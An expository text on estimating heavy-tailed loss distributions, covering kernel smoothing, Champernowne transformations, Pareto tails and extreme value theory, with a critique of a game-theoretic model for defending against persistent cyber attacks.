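Kullback-Leibler loss is an error measure that does reflect the tail. It is the average, over losses drawn from the true distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of the true density to the estimated density. The penalty is large if the estimate assigns almost no probability to losses of a size that does occur. Hall (1987), in *On Kullback-Leibler Loss and Density Estimation*, showed that the behaviour of this loss depends heavily on the tails of both the kernel and the data.

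*Use of Cross-validation Bayes Factors to Test Equality of Two Densities* (Merchant, Hart and Choi, 2020) restates Hall's example, which uses data from a Cauchy distribution, whose tails follow a power law with an alpha of 1. With a Gaussian kernel, the expected Kullback-Leibler loss is infinite. Far above the maximum, the logarithm of a Gaussian bump falls as −*x*²/(2*h*²), so the penalty at size *x* grows as *x*², while the true density falls only as *x*^(−alpha − 1). The product of the penalty and the density has an infinite integral whenever alpha is 2 or less, which covers much of the range that Embrechts and colleagues found in insurance. The 99-loss example has an alpha of 1.5, so its expected Kullback-Leibler loss is infinite at every bandwidth.

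Likelihood cross-validation, a popular way of choosing the bandwidth, has a related failure. It leaves out each loss in turn, estimates its density from the rest, and picks the *h* that maximizes the product of these densities. At a bandwidth of 0.35 million, the other 98 losses in the example give the largest one a density of about 10^−116. A factor that small makes the whole product tiny, so the method picks a larger *h*, which widens every bump to reach the outlier. On Cauchy data the chosen bandwidth grows without limit as the record gets longer, and the curve becomes useless in the middle as well.

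Hall proposed a kernel with a longer tail, proportional to exp(−½(log(1 + |*z*|))²), where *z* is the distance from the centre in bandwidths. Its tail falls more slowly than an exponential but faster than any power. With this kernel, likelihood cross-validation on Cauchy data does approach the bandwidth that minimizes the expected loss. Merchant and colleagues used it in all their tests, though they found a Gaussian kernel somewhat more stable when the data have light tails.

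Carnegie Mellon University's lecture notes *Density Estimation* call Kullback-Leibler loss a poor choice for density estimation because the tails dominate it. That objection is fair when the goal is to estimate the shape of the whole curve, but sensitivity to the tails is useful to an insurer asking about the unobserved range. Even so, a finite Kullback-Leibler loss is only a weak guarantee. With Hall's kernel and the bandwidth left at 0.35 million, the estimated probability of a loss above 100 million in the example is about one in a million, a thousand times too small. The kernel is also symmetric and has a finite mean, so the expected loss remains at 2.49 million.

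Most of that one in a million comes from the bumps on small losses, because there are so many of them. The estimate for a 100 million loss therefore depends mainly on how slowly a bump centred near 1 or 2 million falls off, which the analyst determined by choosing the kernel.

### Smoothing the logarithms

Broniatowski et al. (1989) concluded in *On the relationship between stability of extreme order statistics and convergence* that the data should be transformed or truncated before smoothing, so that the tail can't disturb the rest. The simplest transformation is to take logs of the losses, which are then smoothed with Gaussian bumps before the curve is converted back. Charpentier and Flachaire show that the result is a sum of lognormal bumps, each with its median at a recorded loss and a width proportional to that loss.

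Silverman's 0.9 rule gives a bandwidth of 0.195 on the example's log scale, so moving one bandwidth multiplies or divides a loss by about 1.2. The kernel centered on the largest loss now extends several million above it.

| Size (millions) | True exceedance probability | Gaussian bumps | Hall's kernel | Smoothed logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21.5 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| 25 | 0.008 | about 10^−25 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
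| 50 | 0.0028 | below 10^−1000 | 0.00003 | 0.00000008 |
| 100 | 0.001 | below 10^−1000 | 0.000001 | about 10^−17 |

Taking logs helps a lot just above the maximum. At 25 million the estimate is too low by a factor of less than four, which may be good enough for some purposes. Béranger and colleagues, who build a tail estimator this way, intend it only for sizes "around and slightly beyond the range of the observed data".

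Further out, the estimated tail is again too light, because the logarithm of a power-law loss has an exponential tail and a Gaussian bump has a lighter one. Hall's infinity disappears, since the average of a squared exponential variable is finite, but the estimated probability of a loss above 100 million is still too low by a factor of about 60 trillion. That estimate is determined by the lognormal shape of the single top bump, and nothing in the record supports that shape.

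This time the mean does change, because a lognormal bump has a mean above its median. Smoothing multiplies the sample mean by exp(*h*²/2). In the example, the mean rises from 2.49 to 2.54 million, about a tenth of the way to the true 3 million. Every bump's mean rises by the same percentage, including those on the smallest losses, so the increase doesn't estimate the hidden mean either.

Bolancé and Guillén transform the losses with a shifted power instead of the logarithm, choosing the shift and the exponent so that the transformed losses have almost no skewness. If the exponent is a positive number *b*, Gaussian kernels with bandwidth *h* on the new scale give an exceedance probability that falls roughly as exp(−*x*^(2*b*)/(2*h*²)) far from the data. How fast the tail falls therefore depends on an exponent chosen to make the bulk of the data symmetric.

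Another option is to keep the original scale but vary the bandwidth, using wider bumps where losses are sparse. The standard recipe estimates the density with a fixed bandwidth, then makes the width of each bump inversely proportional to the square root of the estimated density there. In the 99-loss example, the top bump becomes four or five times wider, which puts roughly 0.02% of the probability above 25 million and practically none above 50 million. The first estimate limits the widening, because an isolated loss sits under its own narrow bump, which makes the density there look about 17 times higher than it is. Markovich observes that a variable-bandwidth estimate built from bumps of finite width ends near the edge of the sample, and that with longer-tailed bumps, accuracy far into the tail depends on the form of the kernel.

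### Borrowing a power law from the Champernowne distribution

A better transformation would have a power-law tail built into it. Buch-Kromann (2009), in *Large loss models for general insurance*, develops one from the modified Champernowne distribution, whose distribution function is

*T*(*x*) = ((*x* + *c*)^alpha − *c*^alpha) / ((*x* + *c*)^alpha + (*M* + *c*)^alpha − 2*c*^alpha).

*M* is the median and *c* adjusts the shape near zero. For large *x*, 1 − *T*(*x*) is proportional to *x*^(−alpha), as in the tail of a Pareto distribution. The procedure fits the three parameters to the recorded losses, replaces each loss *x_k* with *T*(*x_k*), smooths these values on the interval from 0 to 1 with a correction at the ends, and converts the result back to the original scale. If the fit were perfect, the transformed losses would be uniformly distributed and no smoothing would be needed.

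*T* maps all very large losses to values just below 1. If the smoothed density there has height *d*, the estimated probability of exceeding *x* is close to *d* × (1 − *T*(*x*)). Smoothing therefore multiplies the fitted tail by a constant. It can't change alpha, which comes entirely from the parametric fit. If alpha is above 1, that fit also gives the estimate a sizeable hidden mean.

This makes the fitting method very important. Maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the whole record most probable, weights each loss equally, and most losses are small. On the 99-loss example with *c* fixed at zero, it gives an alpha of about 3.1 when the true value is 1.5. With *c* at zero, the Champernowne distribution is symmetric on a log scale. The record starts abruptly at 1 million, so a curve that matches the steep left side has to be steep on the right as well.

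The fitted curve puts a probability of about 0.04% above the sample maximum and 0.0004% above 100 million. Correcting the first figure would require a *d* of about 25, and correcting the second would require nearly 300, so no single value can correct both. The example is unfavorable to the method, since real claims rarely begin at a sharp minimum, but nothing in the smoothing step would show an analyst that alpha was twice as large as it should be.

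Buch-Kromann saw the same thing in employer's liability claims. With maximum likelihood parameters, the method seemed to underestimate the tail even after smoothing, because smoothing can correct the fit in the centre, where losses are dense, but not at the top, where they are sparse. Her first remedy was a rule of thumb that matches the fitted 95% quantile to the one in the data. A later version fits alpha using only the losses above a threshold, keeps that tail fixed, and then fits the rest of the curve to the full record. This makes the centre fit a little worse at first, but smoothing corrects it. In her simulations, the resulting tail was comparable to or better than that of a generalised Pareto fit.

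Another of her studies looked at operational losses in six lines of business. The results of purely parametric models depended crucially on the chosen distribution, and adding a kernel correction made that choice matter less. This is good evidence for smoothing within the range of the data. But the correction only rescales the tail, so it can't settle disagreements about alpha at sizes far above the largest observed loss.

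The error can also go the other way. Bolancé fitted the Champernowne distribution by maximum likelihood to a Spanish insurer's motor claims from 1997. For 4,061 claims from drivers aged 30 or over, the estimates were an alpha of 1.145, an *M* of 68 and a *c* of zero. By the formula, about 0.18% of claims, or seven of the 4,061, should exceed 17,000, which was the largest claim in the data. The fitted distribution has a mean of about 480, while the claims averaged 243. Even before smoothing, the model attributes half of the expected loss to the excess over 17,000, which is doubtful because no claim exceeded that amount. Smoothing would lower *d* and so reduce the probability, but the index would stay at 1.145.

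Bolancé adds a second transformation, which turns the roughly uniform values into values that follow a smooth, bell-like beta density. Because the curvature of that density is known, the best bandwidth is also known and the analyst doesn't have to choose one. At the upper end, the beta density falls to zero but a kernel estimate of it stays positive, so converting the estimate back overstates the tail. If the full beta range were used, a positive height at the end would divide the tail index alpha by three, so a fitted value of 1.1 would become about 0.37 and the expected loss would be infinite. Bolancé avoids this by cutting about 1.1% off each end of the beta distribution before smoothing, which restores the original alpha.

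### Joining a smoothed body to a Pareto tail

Hybrid models use a nonparametric estimate for losses up to a threshold and, instead of smoothing the tail, fit a parametric curve above it. In Markovich's version, the threshold is one of the larger recorded losses, and the density above it is Pareto-type. The analyst estimates the tail first, then fits the body, rescales the two parts so that the total probability is one, and if necessary smooths the join.

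The more familiar choice above the threshold *u* is the generalised Pareto distribution. Rached and Larsson estimate the probability of exceeding *u* by counting. The probability of exceeding a larger size *x* is then that fraction multiplied by

(1 + xi × (*x* − *u*)/sigma)^(−1/xi),

where xi is the shape parameter and sigma sets the scale. The body of the model contributes one number to the whole tail, the probability of passing the threshold, and it makes little difference whether that number comes from counting or from a kernel estimate.

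In the 99-loss example, setting the threshold at the eleventh-largest loss, 4.36 million, leaves ten losses, or 10.1%, above it. With the true shape, xi = 0.67, and the matching scale of 2.9 million, the hybrid gives a probability of 0.9% for a loss above the sample maximum and 0.092% for one above 100 million, both close to the truth. With the same scale, the probability of a loss above 100 million falls to 0.006% if xi is 0.33 and rises to 0.3% if xi is 1. This fifty-fold range comes from changing only xi, which the hybrid has to estimate from ten losses.

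Buch-Kromann lists some practical advantages of the Champernowne method over a generalised Pareto fit. The method covers all loss sizes at once, and it never produces a finite maximum loss, as the generalised Pareto fit often does when the tail is only moderately light. Whether the lack of a maximum is an advantage depends on the risk. The insurer in Roth's example can lose at most $20 billion, but a curve that always ends in a power law will put some probability above that amount. A fitted maximum can be just as misleading if it is only slightly above the largest loss so far.

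## Expert ratings and unknown attacks in a computer security model

Kernel smoothing works on any list of numbers, including expert ratings. Rass, König and Schauer (2017), in *Defending Against Advanced Persistent Threats Using Game-Theory*, smoothed experts' ratings of damage to plan defences against advanced persistent threats. These are stealthy attacks on one organisation that combine several methods, such as deceiving employees and exploiting software flaws. Stuxnet, the malicious software that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, is a well-known example. Reliable statistics on such attacks are scarce, so their model relies mainly on expert judgement.

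The model is a game between a defender and an attacker. The defender lists the possible attacks on its network and the countermeasures it could take. For each pair of attack and countermeasure, several experts rate the remaining risk on a short scale, such as low, medium and high, which the model converts to 1, 2 and 3. It then smooths the ratings with a Gaussian kernel and cuts off the resulting curve at a "risk acceptance threshold", above which the organisation accepts losses or insures them. One countermeasure ranks above another if its curve has less weight just below the cut-off. The solution is a mix of countermeasures chosen on the assumption that the attacker wants to do as much damage as possible.

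Rass and colleagues illustrate this with a network of three machines, which an attacker can cross by eight routes. They reduce the game to two attacks and two countermeasures and suppose that six experts gave the ratings below, though not every expert rated every pairing. The last column gives the kernel tail mass calculated from each list, using Silverman's 0.9 rule for the bandwidth.

| Attack | Countermeasure | Ratings | Mass above "high" |
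|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | Patching | 1 high, 3 medium, 2 low | 8% |
| Buffer overflow | Switching off services | 3 high, 1 medium | 38% |
| Remote access | Patching | 3 high, 1 medium, 1 low | 30% |
| Remote access | Switching off services | 3 medium, 2 low | 0.2% |

The recommended plan is to patch 87.5% of the time and switch off services 12.5% of the time. If the defender acts daily, that means switching off a service about every eighth day.

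### The mass above the highest rating

A zero-day exploit is an attack through a flaw that is not yet known. Rass and colleagues claim that their model accounts for such attacks automatically. A Gaussian curve extends past the highest rating, and they call losses in that range "by definition, exactly the events of zero-day exploits". They therefore treat the probability of a loss in that range as the likelihood of a zero-day exploit. They add that this likelihood increases as more experts expect high damage, and that the recommended plan minimizes it.

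In the paper's example, the mass above "high" under the recommended plan is about 23% if the attacker uses the calculated worst-case mix of attacks. Almost all of it comes from the "high" ratings themselves, which carry about 46% of the weight, because half of each bump lies above its centre. The supposed probability of an unknown attack is therefore about half the share of experts who chose the top category.

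The effect of the bandwidth is easier to see with more ratings. Suppose 20 experts use a scale from 1 to 5, and five answer 4, eight answer 3 and seven answer 2. For these same ratings, the mass above 4 is about 13% with a bandwidth of 0.5 and about 20% with a bandwidth of 1.

Now suppose that a 21st expert answers 5 and the bandwidth stays at 0.5. Rass and colleagues define the zero-day range as everything above the largest observation, so the range now starts at 5 instead of 4, and the likelihood of a zero-day exploit falls from 13% to about 3%. The claim that more pessimistic ratings increase this likelihood can therefore fail when a new rating moves the edge of the range. It holds if the edge stays fixed. The mass above 4 rises to about 17% with the new rating of 5, and would have risen to 15% if the expert had answered 4.

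The same thing happens in the paper's example. Patching against buffer overflows has the same ratings as switching off services against remote access, plus one "high". Adding that rating raises the largest rating from "medium" to "high" and reduces the mass above the largest rating from 30% to 8%.

A fixed edge at the top of the scale avoids this reversal but leaves unclear what the region above the edge represents. In one version of the scale, "high" covers any attacker within two steps of the target machine, including one who has already reached it, and no position in the network is worse than that. Elsewhere in the paper, "high" describes an attacker who is one exploit short of full access, so the region above it could represent a complete takeover, but an attacker could complete the takeover through a well-known flaw.

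### Unseen sizes and unseen causes

In the zero-day claim, Rass and colleagues treat a loss larger than any observed as if it had an unseen cause. Before introducing the smoothed curve, they describe a zero-day exploit by its cause, as an action outside the attacker's listed set. They later define it by size, as a loss above the largest observation.

A loss can have a new cause without being larger than past losses. Rass and colleagues note that after a patch closes a known buffer overflow, an unknown number of similar flaws may remain. An attacker who uses one of them to reach the same machine does the same damage as before. A familiar cause can also produce a record loss, as it did at Northridge.

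Suppose that of 100 future incidents, ten use an unknown flaw, five do more damage than any past incident, and only one does both. The probability of a zero-day exploit is then 10%, and the probability of a record loss is 5%. Using the probability of a record loss to estimate the probability of a zero-day exploit would give an answer half the true value, even if the 5% were exactly right. It would also be a poor guide to defense, because four of the five record losses would come from attacks already on the defender's list.

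Estimating the probability of an unseen cause, as the Good-Turing estimate does, requires a record of causes. A list of damage ratings does not provide one, because every rating is for an attack that somebody has already thought of. An expert could allow for unknown flaws when judging whether a countermeasure will work, and so rate the damage higher. But that judgement would affect the whole list of ratings, so the probability mass above the highest rating would not isolate the effect of unknown flaws.

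The distinction also limits what the model can guarantee. Rass and colleagues show that the defender need not know the attacker's motives, because an attacker with other aims can't do more damage than one who aims to maximize it. This holds only if the attacker uses only the listed actions. The guarantee doesn't cover a flaw that opens a new route, even if the resulting damage is well below the highest rating.

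### What a spread of opinions measures

The model turns counts of opinions into probabilities. If five of 20 experts rate the damage at 4, the model gives that level a probability of 25% before smoothing. Rass and colleagues see this as an advantage because experts can answer in words instead of inventing precise probabilities. They cite a warning from the German Federal Office for Information Security that precise figures can make estimates look more objective than they are.

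But a spread of opinions is different from a spread of outcomes. Suppose a patch fails one time in ten, with high damage when it fails and low damage otherwise. If all 20 experts know this and each reports the most likely outcome, they all answer "low" and the model gives high damage a probability of zero before smoothing. Now suppose the damage is always the same, but half the experts think it is high and half think it is low. The model then gives each outcome a probability of 50%, although one of them never happens.

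Rass and colleagues let an expert choose several outcomes and give them different likelihoods, which can reduce this problem. In the patch example, each expert could then put 10% on "high" and 90% on "low", and the average would be correct. This works because the experts estimate frequencies directly, which the verbal scale was meant to let them avoid. Rass and colleagues also suggest replacing opinions with simulated attacks. Repeated simulations produce frequencies, but these are only as realistic as the simulation.

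Asking more people doesn't turn single ratings into frequencies either. If the 20 experts in the earlier example are exchangeable with a 21st, the chance that the new expert gives a rating above 4 is at most 1 in 21, or about 5%. This bound applies to the next expert's rating, not to the next attack. Smoothing gave a much higher figure, 13%, because five ratings are tied at the maximum.

Rass and colleagues concede that a kernel estimate can be quite inaccurate, but argue that the extra error may not matter much because the ratings are subjective anyway. This argument is reasonable for the part of the curve between the lowest and highest ratings, where the experts have at least expressed an opinion. It is much weaker for the zero-day figure, which is zero before smoothing and so comes entirely from the smoothing.

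A better defence is that the bandwidth can represent an expert's uncertainty. An expert who answers 4 may mean anything from 3 to 5, and a kernel centred on 4 is one way to record that. Rass and colleagues similarly put a kernel around a known cost when they need to compare it with an uncertain one, and they describe this as adding a controllable degree of uncertainty.

For this to work, the bandwidth has to come from how unsure the experts say they are. Silverman's rule instead calculates it from how much the experts disagree and how many ratings there are. For the 20 ratings above, it gives about 0.39. If 320 experts split in the same proportions, it gives about 0.22, even though each expert may be just as unsure. If all the experts agree, it gives zero, however unsure each of them is. The bump's symmetric shape is also questionable at the top of the scale. An expert who hesitates over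 the answer "high" is probably considering "medium", but the bump puts half of its probability above "high".

### Ranking defences at the cut-off

Rass and colleagues compare two countermeasures by the height of their smoothed curves at the cut-off, and prefer the one with the lower curve. If the heights are equal, they compare the slopes there, and then higher derivatives if needed. In their experiments, comparing the heights was often enough. When the categories are not smoothed, they prefer the countermeasure with the smaller probability in the worst category, and if those probabilities are equal, they compare the next category down.

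The ranking can therefore depend on a very small part of the curve. Countermeasure A is the one with five 4s, eight 3s and seven 2s, and countermeasure B has nineteen 2s and a single 5.

| Cut-off | Bandwidth | Height for A | Height for B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.027 | 0.040 | A |
| 5 | 1 | 0.084 | 0.024 | B |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.243 | 0.006 | B |

With the cut-off at 5 and a bandwidth of 0.5, the single 5 makes B the worse choice, even though its average rating is lower than A's (2.15 against 2.9). Someone who cares only about the worst outcome might accept that. But doubling the bandwidth reverses the ranking, because the five bumps centred on 4 now reach the cut-off. Moving the cut-off to 4 also reverses the ranking, because this removes most of the bump around the single 5.

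Rass and colleagues acknowledge that moving the cut-off can reverse a preference, and say that no default procedure for choosing it seems possible. Their software uses the largest observation as the cut-off. They advise trying some comparisons and adjusting the cut-off if the results look paradoxical. This can catch obvious mistakes, but only if the analyst already knows roughly what the ranking should be.

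The problem also affects losses measured in money. In the 99-loss example, the true density at size *x* is 1.5 × *x*^(−2.5). A second risk with an alpha of 2 and a minimum loss of 3 million has a lighter tail, but its density is higher at every size from 3 million up to 144 million. A cut-off at the sample maximum of 21.5 million would favour the risk with the heavier tail, and only a cut-off above 144 million would favour the other one. A record of 99 losses is little help in choosing between these cut-offs.

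### The ordering theorem and its correction

The ranking is based on a theorem in an earlier paper, *Decisions with Uncertain Consequences* (Rass, König and Schauer, 2016), which compares losses by their moments. The *k*-th moment is the average of the *k*-th power of the loss, so large losses dominate it when *k* is high. One loss is preferred to another if its moments are no larger from some *k* onwards.

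For example, suppose that one countermeasure leaves a 5% chance of damage 4 and a second leaves a 50% chance of damage 3, with damage 1 otherwise in both cases. The first has the lower average damage, 1.15 against 2. But its moments are larger from the ninth onwards, because 4^*k* is then more than ten times 3^*k*, while damage 4 is only ten times less likely than damage 3. The second countermeasure is therefore better under this ordering.

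According to the 2016 theorem, this method could rank any two losses that are bounded and have continuous densities, and the preferred loss would have the lower exceedance probability at every size above some threshold. Bürgin, Epperlein and Wirth (2021), in *Remarks on the tail order on moment sequences*, disproved both claims. They constructed pairs of smooth, single-peaked densities that cross infinitely often near the upper end of their range. In one pair, each loss has the larger *k*th moment for infinitely many values of *k*, so neither is preferred. In another, one loss is preferred, but there is no threshold above which its exceedance probability stays lower.

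In September 2025 the journal published a correction to the 2016 paper. *Correction* (Rass, König and Schauer, 2025) now requires both losses to lie on a common range from 0 to *a*, and their densities to differ at *a*. The loss with the higher density at *a* then has the larger moments from some *k* onwards, which settles the ordering. The condition on the densities excludes the infinitely crossing smooth pairs, because both densities in such a pair fall to zero at *a*.

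The correction makes little difference to smoothed ratings. Bürgin and colleagues prove that the ordering works for analytic densities, which are curves that a power series describes around every point. A Gaussian kernel estimate cut off at *a* is analytic, so the model can rank any two such estimates even if their heights at *a* are equal.

The game itself needed a larger correction. Bürgin and colleagues showed that a game with such payoffs may have no Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of plans that neither side can improve on by changing its own plan alone. *On Game Theory Using Stochastic Tail Orders* (2021) proposes a lexicographic equilibrium instead, which deals with the goals in order of priority. *Defending Against Advanced Persistent Threats using Game-Theory* (Rass, König and Schauer, 2022), a corrected text of the 2017 paper, explains that such a plan protects against the largest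 losses first. The attacker may still be able to make damage in a lower category more likely. *Correction* (Rass, König and Schauer, 2025), a published correction to the 2017 paper, credits Bürgin and colleagues with showing that the original solution method can settle on a plan that is not an equilibrium. The 2022 text keeps the zero-day claim essentially unchanged.

Even with the new conditions, the theorem doesn't support the claim that the best plan minimizes the zero-day mass. It compares exceedance probabilities below the cut-off, while the zero-day mass lies above it, in the part of the curve that the model removes. Suppose one countermeasure has nine ratings of 3 and eleven of 2, and another has one 4 and nineteen 2s. With a bandwidth of 0.5 and the cut-off at the largest rating, 4, the curves' heights there are 0.049 and 0.040, so the model ranks the second as better. Yet the second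 has 2.5% of its mass above 4, compared with 1% for the first, because the two curves cross at about 4.05, just above the cut-off.

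## Extrapolating the tail with extreme value theory

With kernel smoothing, the shape of the curve above the largest loss comes from a bump the analyst picked for convenience. Extreme value theory gives a mathematical reason to prefer one family of shapes. Two limit theorems show that, under a shared condition, the far tails of very different distributions resemble members of that family. The analyst then has to estimate which member applies, often from a few dozen large losses or fewer.

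### Two theorems with one condition

Take the largest of *n* independent losses from one distribution, subtract a constant that depends on *n*, and divide by another. For many distributions, suitable constants make the result settle into a fixed pattern as *n* grows. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem restricts what that pattern can be. If the maxima have a limiting distribution at all, and it isn't concentrated on a single value, then apart from location and scale its distribution function is

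exp(−(1 + xi × *x*)^(−1/xi)),

or exp(−exp(−*x*)) when xi is zero. This is the generalised extreme value distribution. Hardy and Saunders (2022), in *Chapter 5 of Quantitative Enterprise Risk Management*, compare the result to the central limit theorem, which gives sums a normal limit whatever the distribution of the terms, provided their variance is finite. The approximation is sometimes good at modest sample sizes. For exponential claims averaging $10,000, the exact chance that the largest of 100 stays below $50,000 is 50.9%, and the limit formula gives 51.0%.

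The second theorem, due to James Pickands, Guus Balkema and Laurens de Haan, concerns all losses above a high threshold *u*. Embrechts, Frey and McNeil (2005), in *The Peaks–over–Thresholds (POT) Method*, state it for the excess, the amount by which a loss exceeds *u*. As *u* rises towards the upper end of the loss distribution, the largest gap between the distribution of excesses and a generalised Pareto distribution shrinks to zero. This happens if and only if the maxima have a limit in the sense of the first theorem. The value of xi is the same in both theorems.

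Extrapolation is possible because the generalised Pareto family is stable under a change of threshold. If the excesses over *u* follow a generalised Pareto distribution exactly, so do the excesses over any higher threshold *v*, with the same xi and the scale sigma increased by xi × (*v* − *u*). A curve fitted to losses above 10 million therefore also describes losses above 100 million.

A positive xi means a power-law tail. The probability that a loss exceeds a large size *x* is then *x*^(−1/xi) times a factor, such as log *x*, whose relative change when *x* doubles shrinks toward zero as *x* grows. The average of the loss raised to any power above 1/xi is infinite.

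Distributions with a xi of zero range from the normal to the lognormal. All their moments are finite, and their excesses over a very high threshold are roughly exponential. Embrechts, Frey and McNeil class the lognormal as light-tailed, while Hardy and Saunders call it quite fat-tailed. Both descriptions are fair, because the limit is a poor guide to the tail at the loss sizes insurers actually meet.

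If xi is negative, losses have a finite upper limit at *u* + sigma/|xi|. With a threshold of 10 million, a sigma of 5 million and a xi of −0.25, the limit is 30 million. This fitted limit comes only from how quickly the largest recorded losses become rarer as size increases, unlike a ceiling set by the cost of replacing every insured building.

According to Embrechts, Frey and McNeil, essentially all the common continuous distributions in insurance and risk management satisfy the condition. Some other distributions don't, because their maxima have no limit. One is the distribution Mossel and Ohannessian used in their impossibility proof, in which each outcome is half as likely as the one before. Another has an exceedance probability that falls as 1/log *x*, which makes its tail heavier than any power law. No finite record can show that the condition holds, because the condition concerns how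 the distribution behaves as losses approach its upper end.

### Fitting a tail above a threshold

In practice, the analyst chooses a threshold *u* and treats the second theorem as exact above it. If *N* of the *n* losses exceed *u*, maximum likelihood gives estimates of xi and sigma from the *N* excesses. The estimated probability of a loss above *x* is *N*/*n* times the generalised Pareto formula, as in the hybrid models that join a smoothed body to a Pareto tail. Solving the same equation for the size that a loss exceeds with probability *p* gives

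*u* + (sigma/xi) × ((*n* × *p*/*N*)^(−xi) − 1).

For a return level, *p* depends on the number of losses per year. If a risk produces five losses a year, the hundred-year level is the size that one loss in 500 exceeds.

When the tail is a pure power law, a simpler estimate of xi is enough. Bruce Hill, who also proposed the assumption A(*n*), published it in 1975. To calculate it, one divides each of the *k* largest losses by the (*k* + 1)th largest, then averages the logarithms of these ratios. *Data and uncertainty in extreme risks* (Cohen, 2018) derives a maximum likelihood estimate of the same form for a power law with a known minimum.

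In the 99-loss example, the Hill estimate from the top ten losses uses the eleventh-largest, 4.36 million, as the threshold. It comes to 0.59, against a true shape of 0.67. The estimator is right on average over random samples from this distribution, but the example's evenly spaced losses lack the occasional enormous one that pulls the average up. The estimated probability of a loss above 100 million is

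(10/99) × (100/4.36)^(−1/0.59),

or about 0.05%, half the true 0.1%. Hall's kernel, the best of the smoothed estimates at that size, was a thousand times too low.

The standard error of the Hill estimate is roughly the estimate divided by the square root of *k*. Here it is 0.19, so a 95% interval for the shape runs from 0.22 to 0.96. The same formula that gave a probability of 1 in 2,000 gives about 1 in 11 million at the low end of this interval and 1 in 260 at the high end. The estimated hidden mean ranges from about 2,300 to nearly 10 million, while the true value is 650,000.

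Part of this range comes from treating the sampling error as symmetric, which is a poor approximation with ten losses. The exact interval for the shape of a power law runs from 0.35 to 1.23, giving probabilities from about 1 in 84,000 to 1 in 125. The lowest probability is now much less extreme, but the interval includes shapes above 1, for which the expected loss is infinite.

### Choosing the threshold

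A high threshold leaves few losses to fit, while a low one includes losses that the limiting distribution doesn't describe. Engelke and colleagues call this a trade-off between bias and variance, with the number of losses above the threshold as the effective sample size. Lam and Mottet (2015), in *Tail Analysis without Parametric Models*, point out that no convergence result shows how high the threshold must be, so the choice is ad hoc.

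To help choose a threshold, analysts commonly plot the average excess against the threshold. Under a generalised Pareto tail with xi below 1, the average excess over *v* is (sigma + xi × (*v* − *u*))/(1 − xi), which is a straight line in *v*. Analysts therefore look for the point where the plot becomes straight, though its right-hand end is erratic because each average there covers only a few losses. They can also plot the estimated shape parameter xi for many thresholds and choose a threshold from a range where the estimate is stable.

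In the 99-loss example, a lower threshold is better because the power law holds all the way down. Fitting the top 50 losses gives a shape of 0.64 and a range of about 1 in 15,000 to 1 in 320 for the probability of a loss above 100 million. With real losses, nobody knows whether the extra 40 losses belong to the same tail.

Estimates further out in the tail can depend heavily on the choice of threshold. Del Castillo and Puig (2025), in *Evaluating Probabilities without Model Risk*, fitted Pareto-type tails to daily falls in the Dow Jones share index from 2015 to 2022. They used three thresholds, with 930, 154 and 104 falls above them, and estimated alpha at 4.8, 3.4 and 2.8 respectively. All three fits give a fall of more than 5% about once a year, but the return periods for a fall of more than 20% are 175, 71 and 47 years. They conclude that the threshold has little impact, which is true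 for falls close in size to those observed but not for falls of more than 20%.

Fitting the first theorem's distribution to maxima raises the same problem, except that the choice is of block length rather than threshold. Hardy and Saunders take the worst monthly loss on the main Toronto share index in each of 56 years and estimate a shape parameter of 0.16, with a standard error of 0.10. With two-year blocks, the estimate is 0.39, with a standard error of 0.21. The longer blocks also discard the sixth-largest yearly maximum, a 14% loss, because a larger loss occurred in the other year of the block. The monthly loss with a 0.1% chance of being exceeded in any given year is about 43% using one-year blocks and 77% using two-year blocks.

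### How far past the data the theory reaches

The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem limits the absolute error of the approximation. An error of 0.001 in the distribution of excesses hardly matters where the true exceedance probability is 0.1, but it makes the estimate useless where the true probability is 0.00001. For a fixed threshold, the theorem doesn't guarantee that an estimate of a very small probability is even roughly right.

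Lognormal losses show how this can go wrong. If the logarithms of the losses follow a standard normal distribution, the limiting shape is zero. Yet in a huge sample, the Hill estimate is about 0.47 from the top tenth of losses and still about 0.28 from the top thousandth. Extrapolating from the top tenth gives 2.2 times the true probability for a loss size exceeded once in 1,000 losses, and 65 times the true probability for one exceeded once in a million. A generalised Pareto fit usually adapts better because it has a scale as well as a shape, but it also relies on the shape estimated near the threshold holding further into the tail.

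Sampling error grows more slowly. For a Hill fit, the standard error of the logarithm of the estimated probability is about log(*p_u*/*p*)/√*k*, where *p_u* is the probability of passing the threshold, *p* is the smaller probability being estimated, and *k* is the number of losses above the threshold. Extrapolating from 10% to 0.1% with ten such losses gives a standard error of 1.46, or a factor of about four in either direction. Reducing it to a factor of two takes about 44 losses, and extrapolating from 10% to one in a million with the same precision takes about 275. These figures assume that the power law is exactly right.

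Cohen asks how far an analyst can extrapolate even under that assumption. His method considers many values of alpha, penalises each according to how badly it fits the record, and takes the worst result. An estimate counts as reliable if the alpha that produces this result is near the best-fitting one and doesn't depend on where the analyst cuts off the range of alphas. Estimates of the expected shortfall, the average loss beyond a quantile, generally fail this test once the tail probability falls below some constant divided by the number of observations. If the analyst uses only the *N* losses above a threshold, out of *n* observations in the full record, that probability is conditional on exceeding the threshold. To get the unconditional limit, the analyst multiplies it by *N*/*n*, the share of observations above the threshold. If the constant is near one, the result is about 1/*n* for any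 threshold, which is roughly the probability of exceeding the largest loss on record.

Cohen calls this a best case, because real analysts must also estimate the scale and choose the threshold. The criterion sets no such limit on exceedance probabilities, but only because a probability can't exceed one, which bounds the worst case. The relative error in these probabilities can still be large. Cohen also quotes a 1997 textbook by Embrechts, Klüppelberg and Mikosch, who were "very reluctant" to plot quantiles of 0.9999 or more, because the confidence intervals depend on assumptions that nobody can verify in practice.

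### Averaging over uncertain parameters

A plug-in estimate uses the best-fitting parameters as if they were known, whereas a predictive distribution averages the exceedance probability over all plausible parameter values, weighted by their plausibility. Far from the data, the average is usually higher than the plug-in estimate, because a heavier tail raises a small probability by much more than a lighter tail lowers it. In the 99-loss example, the two ends of the first interval gave probabilities of 1 in 11 million and 1 in 260. Their simple average is about 1 in 520, nearly four times the plug-in estimate of 1 in 2,000.

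For a power law, the full average has a short formula. With a flat prior on the logarithm of alpha, the predictive probability of exceeding *x* is

(*k*/*n*) × (1 + log(*x*/*u*)/(*k* × xi))^(−*k*),

where xi is the Hill estimate. The table applies it to the top ten losses.

| Size (millions) | True probability | Plug-in | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21.5 | 1% | 0.68% | 0.92% |
| 50 | 0.28% | 0.16% | 0.32% |
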